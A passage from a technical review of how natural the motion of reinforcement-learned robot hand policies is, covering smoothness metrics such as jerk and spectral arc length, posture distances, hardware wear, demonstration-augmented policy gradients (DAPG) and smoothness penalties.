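A barely visible tremble raises the integral more than 260-fold, so jerk is very sensitive to the kind of motion that Rajeswaran and colleagues call erratic. It is also sensitive to speed. Doing the same smooth movement in half the time multiplies the integral by 32, and a comparison of raw jerk would therefore penalise a hand for being quick. The last column corrects for this by making the measure independent of duration and size:

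$$\text{LDLJ} = -\ln\left(\frac{T^3}{v_{\text{peak}}^2}\int_0^T \dddot{x}^2\, dt\right)$$

Here $v_{\text{peak}}$ is the highest speed, and values closer to zero mean smoother motion.

On a physical robot, measurement noise also makes jerk hard to calculate, because the calculation takes differences between successive position readings three times. At 100 readings per second, independent errors of only 0.001 radians in the joint angle would produce spurious jerk of about 4,500 rad/s³, far more than the real jerk of the smooth movement. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) illustrates this with two policies for a robot arm placing an orange, with 20 attempts each. For one policy, the jerk across all time steps averaged 88.0 m/s³ with a standard deviation of 132.1. After averaging within each attempt, the two policies differed clearly, at 87.8 and 46.3 m/s³, although they moved at similar speeds.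 Simulated joint angles contain no sensor noise, so jerk would have been easier to calculate for the Adroit policies.

Spectral arc length avoids the third derivative. Balasubramanian and colleagues set it out in *On the Analysis of Movement Smoothness* (2015), a paper from rehabilitation research that *JitterVLA* (2026), a benchmark for robot motion quality, cites. The calculation starts from the speed over the course of a movement and breaks it down into frequencies. If $V(\omega)$ is the strength of frequency $\omega$ and $\hat V(\omega) = V(\omega)/V(0)$, the measure is

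$$\text{SPARC} = -\int_0^{\omega_c}\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{\omega_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d\hat V}{d\omega}\right)^2}\; d\omega$$

This score is the negative of the length of the curve $\hat V$ up to a cutoff frequency $\omega_c$. A smooth reach consists almost entirely of low frequencies, so the curve drops once and stays flat. The tremble adds a bump at ten cycles per second, which makes the curve longer and the score more negative. If the cutoff is below that frequency, the tremble does not affect the score.

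*OmniTacTune* (2026) uses both measures to compare people who handle objects directly with people who operate a robot remotely. The scores describe the motion of the object, not of the fingers:

| Recording | Spectral arc length | Log dimensionless jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | −2.889 | −18.03 |
| Remotely operated robot | −7.320 | −19.70 |
| "Human policy" | −2.664 | −17.29 |

The same people look much less skilled when they work through a remote-control interface, so a person's demonstration on a robot isn't automatically a sample of natural motion. The difference in the last column looks small because the scale is logarithmic, but it corresponds to about five times as much normalised squared jerk. The policy in the last row moved the object more smoothly than the people did, so a better smoothness score does not always mean more human motion.

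Smoothness measures can also give natural motion a poor score. A hammer stops abruptly when it hits a nail, so the jerk at that moment is large even when a skilled carpenter is swinging. A fair evaluation would either exclude the impact or compare the policy with people hammering rather than with people reaching freely.

### Measuring posture and asking people

A hand can have low jerk and still look unnatural. A finger held rigidly in an awkward position has zero jerk, and a hand could close around a hammer along a perfect minimum-jerk curve but hold it between the wrong fingers. Comparing the hand's joint angles with recordings of human hands can detect such grasps.

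Comparing each joint separately is not enough, because human finger joints move together. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, describes a study by the manufacturer Xiaomi that looked for joints with a correlation above 0.8. One example was the joint near the fingertip, which bends along with the middle joint. A distance that takes such correlations into account is the Mahalanobis distance:

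$$d(q) = \sqrt{(q-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (q-\mu)}$$

Here $q$ is the list of joint angles, $\mu$ is the average human posture, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the human joint angles vary and how they vary together. For those two joints alone, with a correlation of 0.8, the distance is 1.6 if both bend 1.5 standard deviations more than average. If the fingertip bends 1.5 standard deviations more than average while the middle joint is 1.5 standard deviations straighter, the distance is 4.7, even though each joint is as far from its own average as before. Adroit's separate actuators allow this second posture, and a measure that ignored the correlation would give both postures the same distance.

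Rajeswaran and colleagues had some of the data for such a test, since they recorded 25 successful demonstrations for each task. But postures within one demonstration resemble each other, so the recordings contain perhaps 25 independent grasps per task, which is far too few to reliably estimate a 24-by-24 matrix for the hand's 24 joints. A common remedy is principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of joint movements that account for most of the variation. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) converts a large collection of human hand recordings to four robot hands and calculates these components for each. It uses them to guide exploration during training, but they could also be used to measure naturalness, for example by calculating how much of a policy's posture they fail to reproduce.

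The result depends on choices made in converting human joints to robot joints. Posture distance also doesn't include the object, so a hand can form an ordinary hammer grip and score excellently while the hammer dangles from two fingers. Adding the object's position relative to the palm, or the points where the fingers touch it, would help. Even then, a rare but natural human grasp would score badly if nobody used it in the recordings.

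People can judge all of these aspects at once. *DreamControl* (2025), a study of a simulated humanoid robot, showed 40 participants pairs of videos side by side in random order and asked which motion looked more human-like. One video came from the new method, which uses a model of human motion, and the other from a baseline called TaskOnly+, which, judging by its name, relies on task rewards. This is close to the comparison that the Adroit study lacked, although it concerns a whole body rather than a hand. The participants' preferences agreed with two automatic measures. One was jerk, averaged over 1,000 attempts and 41 points on the body, which was significantly lower for the new method. The other was the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of one set of motions are from those of a reference set.

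Ratings need a fair number of viewers. If each of 40 people judges one pair, at least 27 have to choose the same side for the result to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Viewers may also rate success instead of naturalness. In one example from *DreamControl*, the baseline robot jumps without first bending its knees, which looks unnatural, but it also fails the task. For Adroit, it would be better to show only successful attempts at matched speeds. Viewers also can't see forces, so a hand that crushes the hammer handle may look the same as one that holds it lightly, although the difference matters a great deal on a physical robot.

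### What erratic motion does to a real hand

Rajeswaran and colleagues list hardware safety among the questions their experiments address. However, they ran no experiments on hardware, and the paper contains no measurements of force, joint-limit contact or collisions, so it does not answer the question.

The motions could damage a physical hand in several ways. A position-controlled actuator pushes harder the further the joint is from its target. If a policy moves the target from an open finger to a closed one in a single step, the motor applies close to its full torque at once. If the target jumps back on the next step, the load on the gears reverses. A joint that presses against its mechanical stop can't move, so its motor draws a high current and heats up. Fingers can also hit each other. Even when no single event is harmful, repeated motion wears out gears, tendons and bearings. In simulation,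 a policy isn't penalized for any of these effects unless the reward includes a penalty for them.

Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ROBEL*, turned some of these risks into numbers. Their benchmark includes D'Claw, a physical hand with three fingers and nine joints, and three of the authors had also worked on the Adroit study. They remark that smooth, elegant behaviour has no generally accepted definition, whereas hardware limits do. For joint positions, the violation score at one moment is

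$$s_{\text{position}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}\left[|\theta_i - \beta_{i,\text{lower}}| < \epsilon\right] + \mathbf{1}\left[|\theta_i - \beta_{i,\text{upper}}| < \epsilon\right]\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle of joint $i$, the two $\beta$ values are its limits, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. The score is the number of joints that are almost at a limit. Two similar scores count the joints that exceed a safe speed or motor current. Under the rules of the benchmark, a task counts as solved only if there are no violations.

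Ahn and colleagues measured these violations while two reinforcement learning agents learned to keep an object turning at a steady rate. Both solved the task, and both committed significant safety violations. This happened although the reward was stricter than any of Adroit's:

$$r = -5|\Delta| - \lVert\theta_{\text{nominal}} - \theta\rVert - \lVert\dot\theta\rVert + 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[|\Delta|<0.25] + 50\cdot\mathbf{1}[|\Delta|<0.1]$$

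The first term depends on $\Delta$, the angle between the object and its target. The second pulls the fingers towards a standard pose, which no Adroit reward does. The third penalises joint speed with a weight of 1, a hundred times the weight in the Farama Foundation's hammer reward. Even so, if all nine joints turn at 1 radian per second, the penalty is only 3 per step, compared with bonuses of 60 for staying on target. The result is consistent with the arithmetic for the Adroit rewards.

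In the same project, 29 of 190 motors broke over about 14,000 hours of training at two sites, or about one every 480 hours. Screws also worked loose, which Ahn and colleagues attributed to vibration from repeated impacts. The hours cover a four-legged robot as well as the hand and include a period when the hardware was still under development, so the rate for a finished hand may be lower. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these motors would have survived smoother motion.

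An experiment in *LAMP* (2026) suggests that jitter can make a real hand fail at a task even when nothing breaks. The paper tested several ways of controlling a physical hand on four tasks, such as pulling a tissue and opening a drawer. When the policy set every finger joint directly, the hand jittered noticeably and often failed to make or keep contact with the object. After imitation learning, it succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts at the drawer and none at the other tasks. After further reinforcement learning on the robot, it succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts at one task and none at the rest. With a control scheme that kept the fingers close to recorded motions, success after the same two stages was between 95 and 100 per cent. That scheme changed more than the amount of jitter, so jitter may not explain the whole difference. All these policies also started from demonstrations, so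 the experiment doesn't measure what happens without human data.

Durability remains a weak point of robot hands in 2026. According to installers cited by Pei, some popular models fail after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object. Leading products are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, while a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. Pei warns that these ratings can't be used to predict when a hand will need replacing, because the loads and definitions of failure differ, but they do give a sense of scale for training on hardware. Training with the shaped relocation reward needed 880 iterations of 200 attempts each. At one grasp per attempt, that would be 176,000 grasps, over a third of the rated life of even the most durable of these hands.

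## Policy gradients augmented with human demonstrations

Trained with DAPG, which uses human demonstrations, the relocation policy reached 90 per cent success after 10,400 attempts, compared with 176,000 for the shaped reward alone. DAPG first trains the policy to copy the demonstrations. During the reinforcement learning that follows, an extra term moves the policy towards the demonstrated actions, with an influence that fades over time.

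### Recording the demonstrations

People often teach a robot arm by physically guiding it through a movement. Rajeswaran and colleagues considered this impractical for a hand as complex as Adroit, so they recorded people performing the tasks in virtual reality. A headset showed the simulated scene in three dimensions, a sensor glove measured the person's finger joints, and a tracker followed the base of the hand. Because the tasks ran in a simulator, the recordings contain the exact state and joint commands at every step.

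Each task has 25 successful demonstrations, with the same variation in starting positions and targets as in training. The relocation set is now public and has 9,942 steps, or about 398 per demonstration, according to its documentation page, de Lazcano's *Human*. In the current version of the task, the policy has 200 steps per attempt, about half as many as people took, although people may have spent some of theirs holding the ball at the target.

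Rajeswaran and colleagues also added random noise of up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the joint commands at every step. A policy trained only on perfect recordings doesn't learn what to do when it is slightly off course, and the noise makes the data cover more of these situations.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions as likely as possible:

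$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $D$ is the set of all demonstrated situations and the actions that went with them. Suppose that the policy's output in situation $s$ is $\mu_\theta(s)$ and that its exploration noise is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = -\frac{\lVert a - \mu_\theta(s)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

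so cloning minimises the squared difference between the policy's commands and the demonstrated ones. The best fit to several noisy commands is their average, so random noise in the demonstrations mostly cancels out, and so does some of the person's own tremor.

The squared difference includes every joint. If the person curls the index finger and the policy raises it, the error grows, even though the relocation reward stays the same. The relocation demonstrations contain 30 commands for each of 9,942 steps, or almost 300,000 numbers specifying how to move the hand. The shaped reward depends on only four quantities at each step, none of which describes a finger.

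Cloning alone was usually not enough to complete the tasks. A cloned policy learns from situations that people reached, but its own small errors lead it into situations that they never encountered. Its commands are less reliable there, so the errors grow. If a policy had, say, a 1 per cent chance at each step of straying too far to recover, it would finish a 200-step attempt 13 per cent of the time. In the hammer task, the cloned policy often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail.

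Even so, this is a much better starting point for reinforcement learning than random movement. A policy that often picks up the hammer will occasionally hit the nail by chance, so a sparse reward is enough to learn from.

### The fading imitation term

After cloning, DAPG runs batches of attempts and calculates a policy gradient, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It then adds another sum over the demonstrations:

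$$g_{\text{aug}} = \sum_{(s,a)\in D_\pi} \hat A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;+\; \sum_{(s,a)\in D} w_k\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

$$w_k = 0.1 \times 0.95^k \times \max_{(s',a')\in D_\pi} \hat A(s',a')$$

The sum over $D_\pi$, the policy's own attempts in the current batch, is the usual policy gradient. The sum over $D$ is the gradient of the cloning objective, multiplied by a weight $w_k$ that depends on the iteration number $k$. This weight is normally positive and the same for every demonstrated action, so the policy moves towards all of them, including any hesitations or clumsy corrections.

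If the weight on the demonstrations were zero, the method would be pure reinforcement learning, and with a very large constant weight it would reduce to behaviour cloning. Ideally, each demonstrated action would be weighted by its own advantage, but measuring that would require extra rollouts or further assumptions. Rajeswaran and colleagues instead use the largest advantage in the current batch. They reason that the demonstrated actions are at first at least as good as the policy's own, but should lose influence as the policy catches up.

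If the largest advantage in a batch is 5, each demonstrated action has a weight of 0.5 at the start of training, the same as one of the policy's own actions with an advantage of 0.5. Multiplying the reward by 10 would multiply both the advantages and the imitation weight by 10, so their balance would not change.

The imitation term is particularly useful when a whole batch of attempts fails and the advantages carry no information about the task, because the update then mostly continues to imitate the demonstrations. In the hammer task, the term can also keep teaching the swing after the policy has learned to pick up the hammer, since cloning at the start could not teach the swing well enough.

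The factor $0.95^k$ halves about every 13.5 iterations. By iteration 50, it is 0.077, so the weight on each demonstrated action is less than 1 per cent of the largest advantage. The following table shows how much of the initial factor was left when each task reached 90 per cent success:

| Task | DAPG iterations to 90 per cent success | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the pen | 30 | 0.21 |
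| Open the door | 42 | 0.12 |
| Relocate the ball | 52 | 0.07 |
| Hammer the nail | 55 | 0.06 |

The imitation term had mostly faded by then, except in the pen task. If the policies in the video trained for longer, the term had faded further. Rajeswaran and colleagues chose this schedule so that the demonstrations would not hold back a policy that had become as good as the demonstrators. They report that performance was not very sensitive to the two constants, but they don't mention whether naturalness was.

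### What keeps the motion human-like

Once the imitation term is almost gone, the sparse reward does nothing to preserve a human-like grip. The policy may still keep one, partly because switching to an odd grip that gets the ball to the target just as reliably would not increase the reward.

The size and number of the updates also matter. The natural policy gradient changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g$$

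where $\delta$ is a constant and the matrix $F$ measures how strongly the policy's actions depend on each parameter. Substituting this into $\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$ gives exactly $\delta$, so every update changes the policy's behaviour by about the same amount, however strong or weak the gradient is. Over 52 updates, the policy can move only so far from the cloned one. The reward-only relocation policy had 880 updates, 17 times as many, and it didn't start from human motion.

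The fixed step size could also cause problems in longer training. Once nearly every attempt succeeds, the gradient is mostly estimation noise, but the updates stay just as large. The fingers' motion could then drift from the demonstrations without lowering the reward. Measuring posture and jerk every 50 iterations in a much longer run would show whether this happens, but Rajeswaran and colleagues report no such experiment. They also do not report one that omits the imitation term after cloning, so it is unclear how much each stage contributes.

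The policy is less likely to keep the timing of the demonstrations. Like the shaped reward, the sparse relocation reward favours speed. The demonstrations averaged almost 400 steps, and a policy that copied their pace might not reach the target within 200 steps. The trained policy therefore probably looks natural more because of the hand's grip and path than its speed.

### How much faster DAPG learned

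The hours in this table are again robot time, and DAPG used the sparse reward in all four tasks.

| Task | DAPG, sparse reward | No demonstrations, shaped reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate the ball | 5.77 hours | 98 hours | 17 |
| Hammer the nail | 6.1 hours | 50 hours | 8 |
| Open the door | 4.67 hours | 16.2 hours | 3.5 |
| Turn the pen | 3.33 hours | 96 hours | 29 |

Rajeswaran and colleagues write that DAPG learned the relocation task almost 30 times faster than training from scratch, but by their own figures it was 17 times faster. The speedup was 29 times on the pen task, so they may have named the wrong task. They also conclude that DAPG trained the policies in under five hours, although relocation and hammering took longer.

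The time saved in the pen task is smaller than it appears, because the 3.33 hours exclude the training of the policy that supplied the demonstrations. That policy had trained for many iterations with a shaped reward. If its training took anything like the 96 hours in the table, learning the task with DAPG took longer overall. The demonstrations for the other three tasks were quick to record. At a hundredth of a second per step, the 25 relocation recordings last less than two minutes in total, although setting up the equipment and discarding failed attempts would have taken more time.

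The hours also leave out the time needed to put the objects back after each attempt. If each reset took ten seconds, the 10,400 relocation attempts with demonstrations would take another 29 hours. Resets would add almost 490 hours to training without demonstrations, so the ratio would stay about the same, but training with demonstrations would take a day and a half of robot time instead of a few hours.

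These ratios compare times under different rewards. When both methods used the sparse reward, the pen task took 322 hours without demonstrations, 97 times as long as with them. Training without demonstrations never succeeded on the other tasks, so they have no ratio. The study therefore provides strong evidence that demonstrations can replace shaping as a way to start learning, at least in simulation.

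### Another way to use the same demonstrations

Rajeswaran and colleagues also compared DAPG with DDPGfD, an extension of DDPG that learns from demonstrations, using the sparse reward for both. DAPG reached high success rates in all four tasks before DDPGfD had made any visible progress.

In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) developed DDPGfD for a seven-joint robot arm that inserts objects such as pegs and clips into sockets. DDPG stores past experience in a memory and learns from it repeatedly. DDPGfD adds the demonstrations to this memory before training, keeps them there permanently and samples them more often than ordinary experience. One network learns from this memory to predict the return of each action, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher predicted returns.

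When only the last step of a demonstration earns a reward, this prediction has to spread back through the earlier steps. In the basic method, each step's estimate depends on its reward and the next step's estimate, so the information moves back one step at a time. DDPGfD also uses the sum of the rewards over several steps, which moves the information back faster. An insertion demonstration had about 25 steps, while one of relocating the ball had almost 400. This could help explain why DDPGfD worked on the arm but not on the hand.

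On the arm, DDPGfD learned nearly as well with a sparse reward as with a carefully tuned shaped one, using 100 demonstrations that Vecerik and colleagues recorded for each task. It also learned to insert the clip from a single demonstration. With a simple distance reward and no demonstrations, plain DDPG moved the plug to the outside of the socket, close to its goal, and never explored the opening.

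DDPGfD's failure on Adroit may have little to do with how it uses demonstrations, because plain DDPG had also failed on these tasks, even with shaped rewards. A fairer test would use the same underlying algorithm for both methods and change only how they use the demonstrations.

The comparison on Adroit measured success but did not measure naturalness. Even if DDPGfD learned the tasks, it would probably preserve less of a person's style than DAPG, because DAPG directly makes the demonstrated actions more likely, whereas DDPGfD uses them as examples of what earns reward. If a human grip and an odd grip have the same predicted return, nothing in DDPGfD's objective favors the human one. DDPGfD's insertion policies also usually took a half to a quarter as many steps as the human demonstrators, so they did not keep the human pace.

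### Did the demonstrations cause the natural motion?

Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the more natural motion to the demonstrations, but the policies trained with demonstrations also used a sparse reward, while the unnatural ones, trained without demonstrations, used a shaped reward. Removing the shaping could have improved the motion by itself. For example, a shaped reward gives the policy credit for bringing the palm close to the ball, which may encourage an awkward approach that a sparse reward would not.

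The pen task offered a way to check whether removing the shaping was enough to correct the odd movements seen with the shaped reward, because the policy there learned with a sparse reward even without demonstrations. Rajeswaran and colleagues report how long this policy took to learn but don't describe how it moved.

The pen task also complicates the claim about human demonstrations, because copying another policy could produce human-like finger motion only where that policy already moved that way. If the resulting DAPG policy looked natural, something other than human data must explain it. If it looked odd, that would support the idea that DAPG copies whatever style its demonstrations have. The general statements about human-like motion do not distinguish the pen task from the others.

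The researchers also made all these judgements by eye, knowing how they had trained each policy. According to *hand_dapg*, the code release includes trained policies and the demonstrations, so it should be possible to measure the difference without repeating the whole study.

*State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Radosavovic et al., 2020) later separated the two changes on the same tasks, using demonstrations that contain states but no actions. Its method, SOIL, trains an inverse dynamics model to estimate the action that leads from one state to the next, then uses the model to fill in the missing actions and imitates them. The study also included DAPG and reinforcement learning without demonstrations.

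In the first version of the paper, Radosavovic and colleagues specify that every method used the dense rewards from the 2017 study. They trained for 1,000 iterations and left out the initial behaviour cloning. The policies without demonstrations still looked unrealistic and exploited a flaw in the simulator, while the DAPG policies looked human-like. Together, the two studies cover all four combinations:

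| | No demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | only the pen task succeeds, motion not described | looks human-like |
| Shaped reward | succeeds but looks unnatural | looks human-like |

The bottom row changes only the demonstrations, so it is better evidence that they caused the improvement than the original comparison is. It also suggests that initial behaviour cloning isn't essential, because the imitation term alone was enough. If Radosavovic and colleagues kept DAPG's schedule, the factor $0.95^k$ had fallen to about 0.00004 by iteration 200. The policy would then have trained for another 800 iterations with almost no imitation and still looked human-like. That would mean the drift is slow or the shaped reward does little to encourage it.

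This evidence still relies on visual judgement. Radosavovic and colleagues also note that demonstrations can themselves introduce jerky movements, as in the hammer task. A demonstrator who wears a glove and cannot feel the nail may swing less smoothly than a carpenter.

Qin and colleagues cite the same study for a result that seems to contradict the 2017 findings. They say it found that reinforcement learning performs about as well, and learns about as fast, with or without demonstrations in most of these tasks, with relocation the exception. Radosavovic and colleagues give a more favourable summary, saying that their method considerably outperforms reinforcement learning alone.

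The findings on final success rates conflict little. In the 2017 study, training with the shaped reward alone reached 90 per cent success in all four tasks, and the slowest task took 880 iterations. A comparison after 1,000 iterations with the same kind of reward should therefore find similar success with and without demonstrations. DAPG needed demonstrations in 2017 because it had only the sparse reward, which never led to success in three of the tasks without them.

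The difference in learning speed is harder to explain. Even the smallest saving in the 2017 study was a factor of 3.5, which is too large to count as similar performance. Some of the gap probably comes from omitting behaviour cloning, since the policy then has to learn the first movements from scratch. Testing DAPG with and without cloning under both rewards would show how much of the gap this explains.

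If a shaped reward does not specify the fingers' posture, demonstrations can change how the hand moves without making it succeed more often. A benchmark that reports only success rates would then make the demonstrations look unnecessary, even though they had corrected the posture.

### Demonstrations on physical hands

Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) took DAPG from simulation to real hardware in *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the original Adroit study. The team used the D'Claw hand to turn a valve by 180 degrees, flip a box, and open a door with the help of a robot arm. Motors attached to the objects measured their angles and returned them to the starting position, so the robot could practise for hours without a person resetting the scene.

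For the valve and the box, the reward depends only on $\Delta$, the remaining angle to the target in radians:

$$r = -|\Delta| + 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[|\Delta|<0.1] + 50\cdot\mathbf{1}[|\Delta|<0.05]$$

Like the Adroit rewards, this reward has no term for how the fingers move. Zhu and colleagues report only one reward for each task, so the runs with and without demonstrations presumably shared it, which would make the demonstrations the main difference between them.

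They recorded 20 demonstrations per task by moving the robot's fingers by hand, which is feasible with nine joints. Training ended when the policy, without exploration noise, succeeded in ten attempts out of ten:

| Task | No demonstrations | DAPG |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the valve | 7.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Flip the box | 4.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Open the door | 15.6 hours | not reported |

The demonstrations made learning about 2.5 times faster, a much smaller speedup than in most of the simulated tasks. The smaller speedup is plausible because the reward is dense and the robot can learn from it alone within hours. There is no result with demonstrations for the door, which took the longest to learn and therefore had the most time to save.

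Zhu and colleagues describe the movements learned with DAPG as "more gentle and legible to humans", and again refer to a video. This supports the Adroit results, but "gentle" may describe speed more than style. They call their demonstrations slow and suboptimal, and a policy that copies slow movements will look gentler even if its movements aren't humanlike in any other way. D'Claw also has only three fingers, so its posture can't closely resemble a human hand's. They could have measured the speed and motor currents of both policies to find out what had changed.

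In hardware tests, DAPG helped the policy cope when the valve started at a different angle, but the policy coped worse as Zhu and colleagues added more noise to its observations and actions. A short demonstration covers a narrow range of situations, which may be why the policy handled large disturbances poorly. In another test, they recorded the demonstrations from starting angles up to 45 degrees to either side. DAPG still learned to turn the valve, though not as well as with the same number of demonstrations from one angle.

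*Learning Prehensile Dexterity by Imitating and Emulating State-only Observations* (2024) presents CIMER, which learns from demonstrations how the hand and the object should move together. It then refines only the hand's motion, by trial and error, until the object moves as planned. The demonstrated style of motion remains the basis for these corrections, unlike in DAPG, where the influence of the demonstrations fades. How natural the result looks still depends on the size of the corrections, because a reward for the object's motion alone would not constrain how the fingers move.

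Demonstrations can also supply intermediate goals. Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, count how often the policy has come close to each state in a demonstration. They find the last state it reaches regularly and choose a goal nearby, so the goals move further along the demonstration as the policy improves. Beyond the goal, a cloned policy takes over and explores.

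A goal in this method is a complete state, so for a robot hand it can include the position of every finger, which is much more specific than a reward for moving a ball. But between goals, the reward depends on the estimated number of steps left, so the policy learns to arrive quickly rather than smoothly. Duan and colleagues designed the method to learn faster and succeed more often. A hand trained this way might pass through human postures but move between them in ways no person would.

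Training by imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards is still in use on physical hands in 2026, for example in *LAMP*.

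## Smoothness penalties and rewards learned from human preferences

Demonstrations show a policy how to move, but someone has to record them. A designer can instead add a term for natural motion to the objective, either a penalty on features such as speed and torque or a reward learned from people's judgments of which motions look human.

### Penalising commands, speed and torque

Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, trained a policy in simulation to turn a cube in the palm of an Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and 16 joints, and then ran it on the physical hand. The reward includes three penalties at every step:

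$$-0.001\lVert a\rVert^2 \;-\; 0.25\lVert q^*_t - q^*_{t-1}\rVert^2 \;-\; 0.003\lVert\dot q\rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is the policy's output, $q^*_t$ the target joint angles at step $t$, and $\dot q$ the joint velocities. The terms penalize large commands, sudden changes in the target angles, and fast finger movement.

Because the velocity is squared, each joint adds to the penalty separately. A joint that twitches at 4 radians per second adds 0.048 per step regardless of how the other joints move, whereas the small velocity penalties in the Adroit rewards barely change when one joint twitches while others are moving. Even so, the weights are low. If one joint's target jumps back and forth by 0.2 radians at every step, the change penalty is 0.01, while the reward for the cube's orientation is 2 per step when the cube is 0.4 radians from its target orientation, and reaching that orientation adds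 250.

Finding a better weight is difficult. Suppose the Adroit relocation reward had an extra term, $-w\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2$, that penalized changes between consecutive commands. The table shows the penalty that three kinds of movement would receive in a 200-step attempt. In the grasp, 20 finger joints close steadily by 1 radian over 50 steps. In the tremble, the targets of the same joints jump back and forth by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) at every step. The exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of the 30 commands.

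| Weight $w$ | Smooth grasp | Tremble | Exploration noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 1,200,000 |

At the lowest weight, the total penalty for trembling throughout the attempt is 0.1, while the reward for holding the ball at the target is about 30 per step, so the penalty has no effect. At the highest weight, the penalty for even a perfectly smooth grasp exceeds the reward of 3,000 for holding the ball at the target for half the attempt, so the best policy is to keep still.

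A weight of 10 looks about right for a trained policy, since trembling lowers the reward as much as arriving three steps late, and the grasp is barely penalized. But an untrained policy hasn't found the bonuses yet. Moving the palm from 40 to 8 centimetres from the ball adds at most 6.4 to its reward over the attempt, while its exploration noise subtracts 1,200. If the program can adjust the noise, reducing it raises the reward far more than reaching for the ball does, and with too little noise the program may never discover the grasp.

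*Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in flying robots that manipulate objects. It compared smoothness weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2. The policy succeeded only with the smallest weight, and training with that weight later became unstable. When the penalty stayed off until a threshold was reached, the policy learned the task with all three weights and still became smoother.

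For hands, the clearest measurements of what penalties cost come from Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*. They added two terms to the rewards for simulated Shadow hands:

$$-c_5\lVert\tau\rVert^2 - c_6\,\tau^\top\dot q$$

The first penalises the joint torques $\tau$, and the second the mechanical power that the motors deliver. They set the coefficients to 0.01 and 0.02 times the scale of each task's reward. The success rates were:

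| Task | Original reward | With torque and energy penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Throw an object from one hand to the other | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Hand an object over | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Remove a pen's cap | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The small differences are well within the variation between training runs, but the bottle cap result falls outside it. The fingers that should have twisted the cap stayed almost straight. A firm grip needs torque, so a torque penalty discourages it. Ding and colleagues report results for only one set of coefficients, and lower ones might have done less harm.

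Joint limits are easier to handle, because a penalty can be zero over most of a joint's range. A typical form, with a safety margin $\epsilon$, is

$$-c\sum_i\left[\max(0,\;q_i-q_i^{\max}+\epsilon)^2+\max(0,\;q_i^{\min}+\epsilon-q_i)^2\right]$$

Even this term can penalise ordinary postures such as pointing, because a straight finger on the Adroit hand is at the lower limit of its bending joints.

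Some designers enforce the limits in the controller, which removes the need to choose a weight. *Geometric Fabrics* (Van Wyk, Handa and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing an artificial dynamical system between the policy and the robot. The policy pushes on this system, and the robot follows the resulting motion. In *DextrAH-RGB* (2024), the system keeps an arm and hand within their joint, acceleration and jerk limits. The version in *ADEPT* (2026) also pushes the robot away from collisions and damps its motion, but it lets the policy move every finger joint separately so that the hand can still shift its grip on an object.

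### Smoothing the policy and filtering its commands

A penalty in the reward also applies to the policy's exploration noise. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids this with CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), which acts on the neural network directly. In a common form, training maximises

$$J(\pi) \;-\; \lambda_T\lVert\mu(s_t)-\mu(s_{t+1})\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda_S\lVert\mu(s_t)-\mu(\tilde s_t)\rVert^2$$

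where $J(\pi)$ is the usual objective and $\mu(s)$ is the network's output before any noise. The temporal term, with weight $\lambda_T$, makes the commands at consecutive steps similar. The spatial term compares the output in situation $s_t$ with the output in $\tilde s_t$, a slightly disturbed copy, so that small sensor errors don't make the fingers jump.

These terms can also be too strong. *L2C2* (2022) points out that the temporal term links every step to the next, which pulls the whole attempt towards a constant command. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) developed a variant, Grad-CAPS, that penalises changes in the rate at which commands change. In the example above, the penalty for the tremble was 25 times the penalty for the grasp. Penalising the squared second difference, $a_{t+2}-2a_{t+1}+a_t$, would raise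 that ratio to about 2,500, because a finger that closes at a steady rate incurs a penalty only when it starts and stops. *LAMP* uses the same difference, unsquared, to measure jitter in a physical hand without counting deliberate opening and closing.

Another solution is to start with a low weight. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep only the temporal term and raise its weight steadily from zero during training. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, among other tasks:

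| Temporal term | Return | Smoothness score (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.29 |
| Full weight from the start | 2,572 | 0.29 |
| Weight rises from zero | 4,251 | 0.56 |

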